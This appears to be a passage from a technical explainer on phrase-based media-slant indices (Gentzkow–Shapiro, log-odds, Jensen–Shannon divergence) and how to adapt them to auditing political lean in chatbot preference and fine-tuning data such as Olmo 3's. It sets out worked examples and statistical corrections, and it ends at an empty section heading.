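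Σ_p (f̃_pn − a_p − b_p × y)²

so it identifies the kind of legislator whose expected phrase use comes closest to the newspaper's. A score of 0.47 means that the newspaper uses these phrases like a member of Congress whose constituents gave Bush 47% of the vote.

Because the intercepts and the denominator are the same for every newspaper, the ranking depends only on Σ_p b_p × f̃_pn, a weighted sum of phrase shares whose weights come from Congress.

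### Scoring a short text

An invented vocabulary of three phrases is enough to show the calculation. Suppose the first regression gave these lines:

| Phrase | a_p | b_p | Expected share at y = 0.3 | Expected share at y = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "death tax" | −0.10 | 0.80 | 14% | 46% |
| "estate tax" | 0.50 | −0.40 | 38% | 22% |
| "minimum wage" | 0.60 | −0.40 | 48% | 32% |

Now take this text: "Farmers want Congress to repeal the death tax. Economists reply that few farms owe any estate tax. The Senate will vote on the death tax on Friday, after it finishes with the minimum wage." It uses "death tax" twice and the other phrases once each, so the shares are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The numerator is

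0.80 × (0.50 + 0.10) − 0.40 × (0.25 − 0.50) − 0.40 × (0.25 − 0.60) = 0.48 + 0.10 + 0.14 = 0.72

The denominator is 0.80² + 0.40² + 0.40² = 0.96, and the score is 0.72 / 0.96 = 0.75. The expected split of these phrases for a legislator at 0.75 is 50%, 20% and 30%, close to the text's split.

The text would score 0.75 whether it went on to support or attack repeal. But if an editor changed one "death tax" to "estate tax", the numerator would fall to 0.42 and the score to 0.44, which matches a mildly Democratic district instead of a safe Republican one. Scores this sensitive are useless for single short texts, but the average newspaper in the sample used the 1,000 phrases more than 13,000 times in 2005. Even papers in the bottom quarter by circulation averaged more than 4,000 uses.

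### How well the scores match other evidence

Gentzkow and Shapiro scored legislators' speeches as if they were newspapers and compared the scores with the legislators' true values, which are known from their constituencies. The correlation was 0.61. They use its square to attribute 37% of the variation in scores to ideology and the other 63% to noise, and they assume the same proportions hold for newspapers.

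The 63% could be too high, because the same speeches were used to pick the phrases, fit the lines and test the scores, which usually makes a method look better than it is. It could also be too low, because Bush's vote share is only a rough measure of a legislator's own ideology. Two members from similar districts can hold quite different views, and the calculation counts any resulting difference in their language as noise.

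The index's design also causes some of the noise. Taddy shows that the formula is equivalent to the first step of partial least squares, a standard method for predicting one quantity from many others. The standard version first puts all the variables on a common scale, so that frequent phrases don't dominate the sum. *Text as Data* (Gentzkow, Kelly and Taddy, 2019) reports that this change alone raises the 37% to 57%, but that figure also comes from the speeches used to fit the model.

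The newspaper data provide some separate support for the 63% figure. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated how strongly a postal district's Republican leaning predicts readership of right-slanted newspapers. Noise in a measure weakens its apparent relationship with everything else, so 63% noise should make this estimate about 2.7 times too small. When they corrected for measurement error, the estimate became 2.6 times as large. Both estimates are imprecise, so the close match is partly luck, but a correction that made no difference would have cast doubt on the 63% figure.

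Newspapers themselves have no true score to check the index against. The nearest substitute was Mondo Times, a website where readers rated papers from liberal to conservative. The index's correlation with these ratings was 0.40 among papers with at least two ratings and at least 25,000 uses of the phrases. The 2007 draft, which did not have the requirement on phrase use, reports a correlation of only 0.24 across 103 papers. Neither correlation is high, but even a perfect index of news slant would not have reached 1, because most papers had only a few ratings and readers were judging opinion pages as well as news.

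The link with local politics is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on a handful of website users. Newspapers scored higher where Bush had done better, and his local vote share accounted for nearly 20% of the variation in scores. If 63% of the variation is noise, his vote share accounts for about half of the rest.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also checked the search results for seven of the phrases. About 71% of the hits came from news stories that the papers had produced themselves, and 10% were inside quotation marks. But for "death tax," about half of the hits were in opinion pieces that the search should have excluded, and 36% were in quotations. A senator's quoted use of "death tax" adds to a paper's count just as a reporter's own use does.

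### A ranking of newspapers

The index only compares newspapers with one another, so Gentzkow and Shapiro say in the 2007 draft that calling a newspaper "less biased" has no meaning in their framework. The average newspaper scored 0.47, but neither 0.47 nor 0.50 is a neutral point.

Absolute readings of slant are risky, as the names for the inheritance tax illustrate. The *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", and the conservative *Washington Times* used it 1.3 times as often, which puts the two papers in the expected order. But congressional Democrats used "estate tax" only 5.6 times as often, and Republicans used "death tax" 8 times as often as "estate tax". Newspapers probably prefer "estate tax" generally, whatever their politics, because it is the standard name. A literal reading would therefore make the *Post* more Democratic than the Democrats and put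 the *Times* closer to the Democrats than one would expect of a conservative newspaper. As with Groseclose and Milyo's news outlets, a shared habit like this does not change the order.

Even the ranking of outlets can depend on the method. Groseclose and Milyo, who used think-tank citations, scored the *Wall Street Journal* as the most liberal outlet. When Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the six newspapers that both studies had scored, their phrase index ranked it second most conservative. The phrase index is probably more accurate, because it is closer to the paper's reputation and draws on a much wider sample of its language.

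A phrase's score also changes over time. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) applied a newer statistical model to congressional speech from 1873 to 2016. In the 1987–1988 Congress, "minimum wage" was one of the ten most Republican phrases, with an estimated 37 uses per 100,000 phrases by Republicans and 19 by Democrats. By 2005 it was on the Democratic list. "American people" leaned Democratic in 2007–2008 and Republican in 2015–2016. Later studies have therefore re-estimated the weights. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) fits separate models to four periods between 1995 and 2008, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) builds new lists of two-word phrases to compare with text from language models.

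### Subject and wording

The index gave a misleading score for one newspaper in the archives, the *Chicago Defender*, a historically Black newspaper that scored more than 13 standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation was about 0.04, so its score was around zero or below, and a score of zero would represent a district where Bush won no votes. A large share of its hits came from one phrase, "African American". In Congress, legislators from more Democratic areas use that phrase much more than others do, so it has a strongly negative slope. The *Defender* used it often because its readers and many of the people in its stories were African American. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded the newspaper from their analysis.

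The *Defender* is the most visible case of a general problem, though it was reasonable to exclude one paper out of 434. The supplement's Democratic list also includes "Rosa Parks" (who died in October 2005), "Asian Pacific American", "senior citizens" and "credit card". The Republican list includes "natural gas", "stem cell", "boy scouts" and "Grand Ole Opry". These phrases reveal something about the speaker in Congress, but most are the usual names for their subjects. A newspaper in a gas-producing town will print "natural gas" often, and the index will place the paper further right as a result.

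A text's score can therefore come from its topics or its wording, and the formula can't separate the two. In the invented vocabulary, changing one "death tax" to "estate tax" took the short text from 0.75 to 0.44. If the editor instead keeps the original wording and adds a paragraph that mentions the minimum wage four more times, the shares become 0.25, 0.125 and 0.625, the numerator is again 0.42, and the score is again 0.44. An article that mentioned the minimum wage and neither name for the tax would get a strongly Democratic score of 0.125, even if it called for abolishing the minimum wage.

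The real counts for the inheritance tax show both kinds of difference, though the wording is much stronger evidence of party than the subject. Republicans brought up the tax 411 times under one name or the other, and Democrats 230 times. If the parties spoke about equally in 2005, a mention of the tax had a 64% chance of coming from a Republican. The chance was 91% if the speaker said "death tax," but a mention of the "estate tax" had an 81% chance of coming from a Democrat.

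Gentzkow and colleagues found the same pattern across Congress. They sorted phrases into 22 topics, such as taxes, immigration and defence, and compared how well an observer could guess a speaker's party from the topic alone and from the choice of phrase within a topic. The choice of phrase revealed much more, and it accounted for most of the recent growth in partisan language. In 1990 an observer who heard a one-minute speech would have given the speaker's true party an average probability of 57%, and by 2008 this had risen to 73%.

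In congressional speech, a phrase index may mostly measure wording rather than subject matter, because members of Congress debate the same bills in the same weeks, which limits how far their subjects can diverge. Newspapers have no common agenda, and neither do people typing questions into a chatbot, so differences in subject may affect the index more there. Topics are also broad categories, so these estimates attribute some narrower choices of subject to wording. Within labour policy, for example, they count "minimum wage" as a choice of phrase, although it names a particular policy and has no obvious Republican synonym.

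A cleaner test of wording uses only phrases that name the same thing, such as "death tax" and "estate tax" or "personal accounts" and "private accounts", and compares how often a source uses each. The *Post*'s ratio of 13.7 and the *Times*'s ratio of 1.3 don't depend on how much either paper wrote about the tax. But there are few such pairs, so most texts contain none of them. The test also doesn't measure which subjects a source chooses to cover, and that choice can itself be a form of slant.

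For newspapers, an index that mixes choice of subject with choice of words may be acceptable, since editors make both choices. In a preference dataset, the subjects come mostly from the prompts and the words from the responses. If users ask more about student loans than about border security, a phrase index will place the responses further left, even if the model that wrote them is equally likely to use either party's wording on a given subject.

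## Applying phrase-based indices to chatbot responses

Preference pairs partly control for subject, because both responses answer the same prompt. If a user asks about student loans, the chosen and rejected responses will probably both mention student loans, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the subject's effect. An auditor can use the difference to judge more directly whether the labels favour one party's language.

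### Subtracting the rejected score from the chosen score

With Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper formula, the difference for pair i is

d_i = Σ_p b_p (f_p,chosen − f_p,rejected) / Σ_p b_p²

where f_p is phrase p's share of the listed phrases in a response and b_p is its slope in Congress. The intercepts cancel. A negative d_i means that the chosen response used more Democratic language than the rejected one.

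Take the invented vocabulary from the previous section, in which "death tax" has a slope of 0.80, "estate tax" and "minimum wage" each have −0.40, and the denominator is 0.96. A user asks how inheritance is taxed. The chosen response says "estate tax" three times and "death tax" once, and the rejected response says each twice. Then

d = [0.80 × (0.25 − 0.50) − 0.40 × (0.75 − 0.50)] / 0.96 = −0.31

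Scores for single short texts are too unstable to use, so the quantity to report is the average of d_i over all political pairs.

To get a margin of error, an auditor can bootstrap by prompt. The auditor draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, keeps every pair for each drawn prompt, and recomputes the average. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives the interval. Drawing individual pairs would be a mistake, because pairs from one prompt share a subject and often a response. In Community Alignment, for example, one choice among four responses yields three pairs with the same chosen response. If those three pairs carried no more information than one, treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

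An average near zero could mean either that the labels are even-handed or that the paired responses hardly differ in their language. The spread of d_i can help distinguish the two, but noise also adds to the spread, so it should be compared with a baseline, for example the spread across pairs of responses that the same model wrote to the same prompt.

### Changes for chatbot text

The 2005 phrase list is no longer usable. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the index from the 2021 Congressional Record to score Reddit comments. Their Republican phrases include "voter ID laws" and "gas prices", and the Democratic ones include "gun violence" and "American rescue plan". A list from a single year dates quickly, as "Afghan security forces" on the Republican side shows. It also needs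 checking by hand, because "federal income tax" appears on both parties' published lists, although the lists are supposed to show which party used a phrase more. Pooling several years of speeches would stop one bill from dominating, but it would also mix in phrases that have since changed sides.

The list also has to exclude phrases that chatbots never use. *Media Slant is Contagious* used a similar filter, keeping only two-word phrases that occurred in both congressional speeches and newspapers, then dropping rare ones, which left 14,224. For chatbot responses, the natural approach is to count phrases in the chosen and rejected responses together, so that the filter can't favour either label.

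Phrases copied from the prompt can also distort the scores. If a user asks whether the "death tax" hurts farmers, a response may repeat the phrase only to make clear what it is answering. Subtracting one response's score from the other's cancels this effect when both repeat the phrase equally often, but if only one restates the question, that response gets a more Republican score. The simplest fix is to ignore any phrase that appears in the prompt. This discards some real evidence, because a response that replaces the user's "death tax" with "estate tax" has made a political choice of words, so it makes sense to report results with and without these phrases.

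The same problem may affect one of Wang and colleagues' own findings. They report that comments probably written with a language model's help move towards the political position of the post they answer. They measured position by the phrases each comment used, so some of this movement could come from comments repeating the post's wording.

Quotation and rebuttal are harder to handle. Deleting text inside quotation marks deals with a sentence such as "Critics call it a 'death tax'". But a response arguing that voter ID laws prevent very little fraud uses a Republican phrase, without quotation marks, to make a Democratic argument. Partisans often talk about the other side. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) found that 52.5% of segments on the liberal channel MSNBC expressed negative sentiment towards Republican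 views, while 39.3% reinforced Democratic ones. No phrase list can fix this, but an auditor can read a few hundred occurrences of listed phrases and record whether the response endorses, reports or disputes the idea. If disputes are more common among chosen responses than rejected ones, the average difference between the two groups could have the wrong sign.

Length can create a difference where none exists. Suppose an index gives each Republican phrase +1 and each Democratic phrase −1, averages them within a response, and assigns zero to a response with no listed phrases. All responses come from one source, and 60% of its listed phrases are Democratic. A 100-word response has a 60% chance of containing no listed phrase, so a 400-word response has a chance of 0.6⁴, or 13%. The average scores are then

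short: 0.40 × (−0.2) = −0.08

long: 0.87 × (−0.2) = −0.17

If annotators simply prefer longer answers, chosen responses will appear more Democratic than rejected ones by up to 0.09, even though politics played no part in the choice. Dividing the sum of the phrase weights by the response's total word count removes this bias, because the expected score then no longer depends on length. A second check is to fit

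d_i = α + γ × (chosen length − rejected length) + error

and report α, the estimated difference for two responses of equal length.

### Why two identical groups can look different

An auditor might look for phrases that distinguish chosen from rejected responses in the dataset itself, instead of taking phrases from Congress. This avoids outdated lists, but it has a serious statistical problem that Gentzkow and colleagues identified when studying congressional speech.

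They define partisanship as the probability that an observer assigns to a speaker's true party after hearing one phrase, if the observer starts out thinking that both parties are equally likely. Let r_j be the share of Republican speech made up of phrase j, and d_j its share of Democratic speech. On hearing the phrase, the observer's probability that the speaker is a Republican is

ρ_j = r_j / (r_j + d_j)

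and partisanship is the average probability given to the correct party:

π = ½ Σ_j r_j ρ_j + ½ Σ_j d_j (1 − ρ_j)

The value of π is 0.5 if the parties speak identically and 1 if they have no phrases in common. The same definition works for chosen and rejected text, with the two labels in place of the two parties.

The obvious way to estimate π is to insert the observed shares into the formula. Suppose we have four chosen and four rejected responses from eight different prompts, and each contains one phrase from a list of four. All eight come from a source that uses the four phrases equally often, so the true value of π is 0.5. By chance, the counts come out like this:

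| Phrase | Uses in chosen responses | Uses in rejected responses | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tax rates" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "public health" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "small business" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "middle class" | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Here ρ is the probability that a response is a chosen one. The estimate is

½ × (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) + ½ × (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75

"Tax rates" happened to occur twice among the chosen responses. The formula treated the phrase as a sign of a chosen response because of those two occurrences, then counted the same two occurrences as successful guesses.

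This doesn't average out over repeated samples, because a chance imbalance in either direction raises the estimate. If both sides come from the same source and each contains N phrase uses, the estimate exceeds 0.5 by about

K / (4N)

on average, where K is the number of different phrases that appear in the combined text. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 phrase uses on each side and 12,000 different phrases. Two identical groups would then get an estimate of about 0.65. A dataset ten times larger, with 50,000 different phrases, would get 0.56. Someone comparing the two would conclude that the smaller dataset is more one-sided, when neither has any asymmetry at all.

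Gentzkow and colleagues had 287 million phrase uses, but spread over 72 Congresses and 508,352 distinct phrases. They tested the simple estimate by assigning speakers to parties at random, which makes the true value 0.5 in every Congress. The estimates were still far above 0.5 and rose and fell over time much like the estimates from the real data. Taken at face value, the simple method implied that congressional language was more partisan in the distant past than it is now. Some bias remained even when they excluded 99% of the phrases.

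### The leave-out estimator

Their first solution is to judge each speaker's phrases using only what other people said. For every speaker i, they compute ρ from all the other speakers, apply it to i's own phrases, and average the results within each party:

π_LO = ½ × (average over Republicans of Σ_j r_ij ρ_j,−i) + ½ × (average over Democrats of Σ_j d_ij (1 − ρ_j,−i))

Here r_ij or d_ij is phrase j's share of speaker i's own speech, and "−i" means that speaker i is left out.

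In the example, two of the four chosen responses say "tax rates". When either is left out, one of the three remaining chosen responses uses that phrase and no rejected response does, so ρ is 1 and the guess is correct. The other two chosen responses say "public health" and "small business". When either is left out, no remaining chosen response uses its phrase and one rejected response does, so ρ is 0 and the guess is wrong. The four chosen responses therefore average 0.5. The rejected responses also average 0.5 by the same reasoning, so the estimate is 0.5.

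The leave-out estimate won't always be exact, and a small bias remains because ρ is a ratio of noisy quantities. But when Gentzkow and colleagues assigned parties at random, the leave-out estimates stayed close to 0.5 throughout the period. Their preferred method instead fits a model with a penalty that sets a phrase's party effect to zero unless the data clearly support one. The model can also control for characteristics such as a speaker's region.

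For preference data, the estimate should leave out the whole prompt rather than a single response. Suppose only one prompt in the dataset concerns rent control, and both of its responses use the phrase "rent control". Leaving out only the chosen response would keep the rejected one in the comparison, so the phrase would look like a sign of rejection and push the estimate below 0.5. Leaving out the whole prompt removes the phrase from the calculation.

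The random reassignment also carries over easily. The auditor swaps the chosen and rejected labels in each pair with probability one half, then recomputes the estimate. Repeating this a thousand times gives the values to expect when the labels are unrelated to the text. Pairs that share a prompt should be swapped together.

The chosen-minus-rejected score doesn't have the same upward bias as long as its weights are estimated from congressional speeches, because chance patterns in the chat data can't affect those weights. Chance patterns in the speeches do make some phrases look more partisan than they are, but this mostly adds noise to the score.

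π does not show which way a dataset leans politically. A value of 0.6 means that chosen and rejected responses use different phrases, but those phrases might be apolitical, such as "here are some" and "I'm sorry". Restricting the vocabulary to political phrases helps, but the auditor still has to check which phrases are more common in chosen responses and which are more common in rejected ones.

### Log-odds with a prior

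Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, developed a method that is better suited to finding those phrases. They wanted to identify the words that distinguish two groups of speakers, such as Democrats and Republicans in the Senate, without giving too much importance to very rare or very common words. For phrase w, with y uses among n phrase uses on each side, the method computes

δ_w = log[(y_chosen + α_w) / (n_chosen + α_0 − y_chosen − α_w)] − log[(y_rejected + α_w) / (n_rejected + α_0 − y_rejected − α_w)]

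The prior α_w acts like extra uses of the phrase, added to both sides in proportion to its frequency in some background text, and α_0 is the total of these extra uses. The method then divides δ_w by its approximate standard error:

z_w = δ_w / √[1 / (y_chosen + α_w) + 1 / (y_rejected + α_w)]

Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each contain 100,000 phrase uses and α_0 is 10,000. One phrase occurs 3 times in chosen responses and never in rejected ones, with a prior of 0.2. Its raw odds ratio is infinite, but its z is only 1.2. Another phrase occurs 300 times in chosen responses and 200 times in rejected ones, with a prior of 25. Its odds ratio is about 1.5, but its z is 4.3, so it ranks much higher.

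Software guides such as topica's *Distinguishing words* treat a z beyond ±1.96 as significant. That threshold is too lenient for a list of 10,000 phrases, since about 500 would pass by chance. The standard error also assumes that uses of a phrase are independent, but a response about rent control may contain "rent control" eight times. Swapping labels at random within pairs gives a more trustworthy threshold because it shows how large the biggest z tends to be when the labels are meaningless.

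*Artificial Impressions* (2025) applied log-odds with a prior to the content and style of chatbots' responses, using 10,000 user prompts from a public collection of conversations as the background text. For a preference dataset, a pool of responses would be a better background, because prompts and responses are written very differently. The method complements the congressional index well because it can find political phrases that no politician uses, though someone then has to decide which phrases are political and which side they belong to.

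### From Congress to other kinds of text

Any index with weights derived from congressional speech relies on phrases meaning roughly the same thing outside Congress. Dutta and colleagues tested this for television. They selected the 1,000 most partisan two-word phrases in congressional speeches that also appeared at least 20 times in their news transcripts. They trained a regression to predict each legislator's ideology, as measured by roll-call votes, from how often the legislator used each phrase. They then applied it to television segments of about 800 words that people had rated for their politics.

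| Text | Correlation with the reference measure |
|---|---|
| Held-out congressional speech | 0.849 |
| 250 television segments rated by three research assistants | 0.225 |
| Television segments labelled by people for an earlier study | 0.119 |

A correlation of 0.225 means the index accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ratings. Even this may be an overestimate, because Dutta and colleagues chose the 250 segments to cover the whole range from liberal to conservative, and a wide range usually raises a correlation.

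Part of the drop comes from the amount of text, since a legislator's collected speeches are far longer than five minutes of television. But length can't explain all of it, because a method based on Gentzkow and colleagues' measure reached a correlation of 0.819 on 224 of the same segments. That method learned its phrases from television instead of Congress, by comparing the wording of cable segments with that of the broadcast networks. It may also have benefited from phrases that identify a channel without being political, such as presenters' names, so the advantage of learning from the right kind of text could be smaller than it appears from these figures.

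*Media Slant is Contagious* shows a milder version of the same loss. Its congressional model classified 71% of Republican speeches and 42% of Democratic speeches as right-wing, a gap of 29 percentage points. For cable transcripts, the figures were 48% for Fox News and 34% for MSNBC, a gap of 14 points. The cable gap is smaller partly because 17% of the transcripts scored exactly zero, compared with under 1% of the speeches. Without the zero scores, it grows to 18 points. An auditor could report a difference between chosen and rejected responses as a fraction of the gap between Republicans and Democrats in Congress, which is easier to interpret than a raw score.

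Reddit comments are much harder to score because they average only 34 words. In Wang and colleagues' data, the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile of the slant scores were all zero, so the index provided no information about at least half of the comments. They compared the scores with seven machine-learning classifiers of political leaning and found positive, statistically significant relationships with all of them, which they took as support for the index. But even the best classifier explained less than 0.1% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.03. With 6.9 million comments, almost any relationship is statistically significant. The classifiers may be poor too, but this is very weak evidence that the index works on comments.

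Another reason for doubt is that the index's results do not match the forum's reputation. The comments came from r/politics, which is generally regarded as left-leaning, but of those whose authors the index classified as liberal or conservative, 61% came from authors it classified as conservative. Liberal commenters may have used Republican phrases to criticise Republican policies. Wang and colleagues used the index to argue that ChatGPT's release made political discussion on the forum more polarised. That argument concerns what people posted, sometimes with a chatbot's help, and not the data used to train the chatbot.

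### Chatbot output compared with congressional speech

David Rozado applied phrases from congressional speeches directly to text written by language models in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He took the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of each party from speeches between 2010 and 2022. He removed phrases that were rare in a sample of *New York Times* articles, as well as the 100 most common. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures.

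He compared the models with the parties using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_j P_j log₂(P_j / M_j) + ½ Σ_j Q_j log₂(Q_j / M_j), where M_j = (P_j + Q_j) / 2

P_j is phrase j's share of the model's partisan phrases, and Q_j is the same phrase's share of a party's partisan phrases. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for distributions with no phrases in common. Rozado computed each model's distance from the Democrats minus its distance from the Republicans, so a negative result means the model's language is closer to the Democrats'.

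All 20 chatbots had negative scores. Base models, which have had only pretraining, also had negative scores, but much closer to zero. Rozado included two models that had been deliberately fine-tuned on partisan text. Leftwing GPT scored strongly on the Democratic side, while Rightwing GPT scored only slightly on the Republican side.

Rightwing GPT was trained to be right-wing but barely registers as Republican, which suggests that the zero point is in the wrong place. Ordinary neutral prose may well register as Democratic, a possibility Rozado himself raises. Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget" and "marine corps". The prompts may also contribute, since "voting rights" is both one of the topics he asked about and one of the Democratic phrases.

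Small samples inflate this divergence for the same reason they inflate π, since P_j / M_j is twice the observer's probability ρ_j. Most of this inflation should cancel when Rozado subtracts one distance from the other, because both use the same model text. The problem with everyday English doesn't cancel, so the ranking is more reliable than the position of zero, as with newspapers.

Rozado also validated the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' politics by AllSides, a company that rates media bias. This is much higher than the 0.225 for television, but Rozado scored everything an outlet had published in a year, which averages thousands of articles. If an index has a correlation of 0.225 with the politics of single segments, and its errors are independent, its average over 100 segments with the same leaning would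 have a correlation of about 0.92. Averaging would not remove errors that all point the same way, such as those caused by a habit of discussing one party's favourite subjects.

These results describe what models write, which could reflect any stage of their training. They are relevant to training data only when developers use one model's answers as examples for another. For example, the Dolci SFT set contains answers from GPT-4.1, so a Democratic tilt in that model's language would become part of the data. Rozado tested the earlier GPT-4o, and even a direct test of GPT-4.1 would not show which responses are labelled as better in a preference dataset.

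### When a phrase index is informative

No published study appears to have applied a phrase-based slant index directly to a preference or SFT dataset. Its accuracy on such data is unknown, and the television results are a reason not to assume that it works.

An auditor should therefore first test the index on answers whose slant is known. They could take several hundred political prompts from the dataset, have a model write one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer of similar length to each, and check whether the index distinguishes them. They could then label the left-leaning answer as chosen in 50%, 60% and 70% of the pairs and check whether the average difference between chosen and rejected answers grows with that share. If the index can't detect this planted asymmetry, finding none in the real labels wouldn't show that they are balanced.

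The dataset also needs a lot of political text. Suppose the difference d_i has a standard deviation of 0.5 among pairs where both responses contain listed phrases. Estimating the average to within 0.02 either way takes

(1.96 × 0.5 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,400

such pairs, or 24,000 political pairs if only one in ten qualifies. Many datasets with hundreds of thousands of comparisons won't have that many, since most of their prompts have nothing to do with politics.

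How well an index detects slant also depends on the topic. It is most likely to succeed on issues such as inheritance tax, immigration and abortion, where the parties use rival names for the same thing. On rent control or zoning, two responses can recommend opposite policies in nearly the same words, in which case d_i will be close to zero. Reporting results by topic would show whether the overall average comes mostly from one or two issues.

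SFT data are harder to assess because there is no rejected response to subtract. A raw score would reflect the subjects of the prompts and the ordinary vocabulary of chatbots as well as the politics of the answers, which is the difficulty with Rozado's zero point. A better method would be to have several other models answer the same prompts and compare the scores of their answers with those of the example answers. That could show that the examples use more Democratic language than the other models' answers, though those answers may themselves lean to one side.

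Even a well-tested index measures the slant of a response, not its stance on an issue. A person or a language model has to read the chosen responses to find out whether those that use the phrase "gun violence" more often also favour gun control more.

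## Classifying whole documents by political leaning

A language model can classify a whole response by which side it favours, and can do this for hundreds of thousands of documents. A phrase index can't show which policy a response supports, and it can't score a response that contains none of its phrases.

Researchers used this approach to estimate the political balance of Olmo 3's training data, in work first posted in September 2025 and since revised. They found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in the pretraining data and a much larger imbalance in the fine-tuning data, with a left-to-right ratio above six to one for SFT. The direction of this result is probably right, but its size is less certain because one-sided political documents are so rare in fine-tuning data that a tiny error rate in classifying the other documents could change the ratio a lot.

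### Six corpora and two models

The researchers sampled documents from six corpora. Four belong to Olmo 3: the main pretraining collection (Dolma 3), a collection for a later phase of pretraining (Dolmino 3), the SFT data and the DPO data. The other two, the Pile and RefinedWeb, are older pretraining collections used to train other open models.

Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left, neutral or right. If one label was left and the other neutral, the document counted as left, and if one was right and the other neutral, it counted as right. If one was left and the other right, the document got Gemma 4's label, because that model had done better on a test set of news articles.

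The prompt lists partisan language, policy positions and framing as the criteria for judgement, with "death tax" and "estate tax" as examples of partisan language. The method is therefore less independent of phrase counting than it seems. Each label also combines slant and stance, so when the two point in different directions, readers can't tell from the label which one determined it.

The neutral category includes both Python code, which has no politics, and an even-handed explanation of gun control, which is political but takes no side. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) treats detecting whether a text is political and classifying its leaning as separate tasks. This design would be better for fine-tuning data, since developers often want a chatbot to give balanced answers to political questions, and an auditor would want to know how many examples contain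 such answers.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents in Olmo 3's data

| Olmo 3 data | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning document | Content asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.77 | +0.28 |
| SFT | 6.28 | +0.73 |
| DPO | 4.46 | +0.63 |

The SFT ratio comes from 3,289 left-leaning and 523 right-leaning documents. These made up 2.27% and 0.36% of the sample, which implies about 145,000 documents in total. For a ratio of two counts, the standard error of the logarithm is roughly

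√(1/3,289 + 1/523) ≈ 0.047

so the 95% interval runs from about 5.7 to 6.9. The interval reflects only the luck of which documents ended up in the sample. It assumes that every label is correct.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also differ in subject. The researchers listed the 20 most common topics in each group. In the SFT data, both lists included elections, war and China, climate change and renewable energy, workplace discrimination, and Christianity. Only the left-leaning list included city budgets, gay and Black communities, affordable housing, and racism on social media. Only the right-leaning list included guns, markets and business, Israel and the Palestinians, and the punishment of crime.

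Some of the asymmetry may therefore come from the prompts. Suppose a model gives left-leaning answers to 90% of housing prompts and 40% of gun prompts, and right-leaning answers to the rest. With 900 housing prompts and 100 gun prompts, the dataset will have 850 left-leaning and 150 right-leaning answers, a ratio of 5.7. With 500 of each, the ratio will be 1.9, though the model behaves the same way on each topic. Reporting the ratio for each topic would show how much of the 6.28 depends on the mix of topics.

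A related count for the older Olmo 2 suggests that the lean is concentrated in one area. The researchers used a separate classifier to label documents as supporting or opposing particular policies. In Olmo 2's SFT data, 1,466 documents supported what they call a liberal society, which covers civil rights, gender equality and protections for minorities, and 43 opposed it. Far fewer documents took a position on free-market policies (44 in favour, 108 against) or on restricting migration (17 in favour, 87 against).

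The documents about equality may not all be politically left-wing. One topic in the audit has the keywords "request", "assistant", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful", which suggests a chatbot declining to write something offensive. Plenty of conservatives would also decline to write a sexist joke. This topic was common among both left-leaning and right-leaning SFT documents, so it can't fully explain the imbalance. But if many of the left-leaning documents are refusals of this kind, the ratio is weaker evidence of a slant on taxes or immigration than a reader might assume.

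### What a "document" is in the DPO data

For SFT data, the natural document to classify is a prompt with its example answer. A preference pair has two answers, so the DPO ratio of 4.46 is hard to interpret without knowing which of them the classifier processed.

The audit probably treated each preference pair as one document. It covered about 255,000 DPO documents, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, puts the Dolci preference dataset at about 260,000 pairs. Classifying every response separately would have produced about 520,000 documents. The count would also fit if the researchers had classified responses separately but sampled only about half of them. If each pair was one document, that document could contain the chosen response, the rejected response or both. It probably also contained the prompt, because "user" and "assistant" appear among the topic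 keywords.

The two invented datasets from earlier show that the choice matters a great deal. Dataset A had four times as much left-leaning text as right-leaning, but evenly split labels. Dataset B had equal amounts of each, but the left-leaning response was preferred 70% of the time.

| What the classifier sees | Left-to-right ratio in A | Left-to-right ratio in B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses only | 4 | 2.3 |
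| Rejected responses only | 4 | 0.43 |
| Every response as its own document | 4 | 1 |
| Both responses joined into one document | 7 | no left or right documents |

The last row assumes that a document with one left-leaning and one right-leaning response counts as neutral, which is likely when the prompt is about balance. Joining the responses would then hide every contrast pair, which is where the labels show whether left-leaning or right-leaning responses are preferred more often.

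A ratio of 4.46 could therefore come from a dataset like A, where DPO would leave the model's political balance unchanged, or from one whose labels strongly favour the left. The ratio is evidence of content asymmetry in whichever text the researchers classified, but it doesn't measure label asymmetry.

Anyone could fill this gap with the published data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) quotes Goodfire researcher Ekdeep Singh Lubana as saying that Dolci's openness gave the company's team access to individual chosen and rejected responses. An auditor could run the same two models on each response separately and count how often the left-leaning response was the chosen one.

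Dolci might contain enough contrast pairs for a useful estimate of the left's win rate. In Olmo 2's DPO data, about 2.1% of documents leaned left or right. The same share of Dolci would be about 5,500 pairs. If a fifth of them were contrast pairs, as in dataset A, the estimate's margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

### False positives in rare categories

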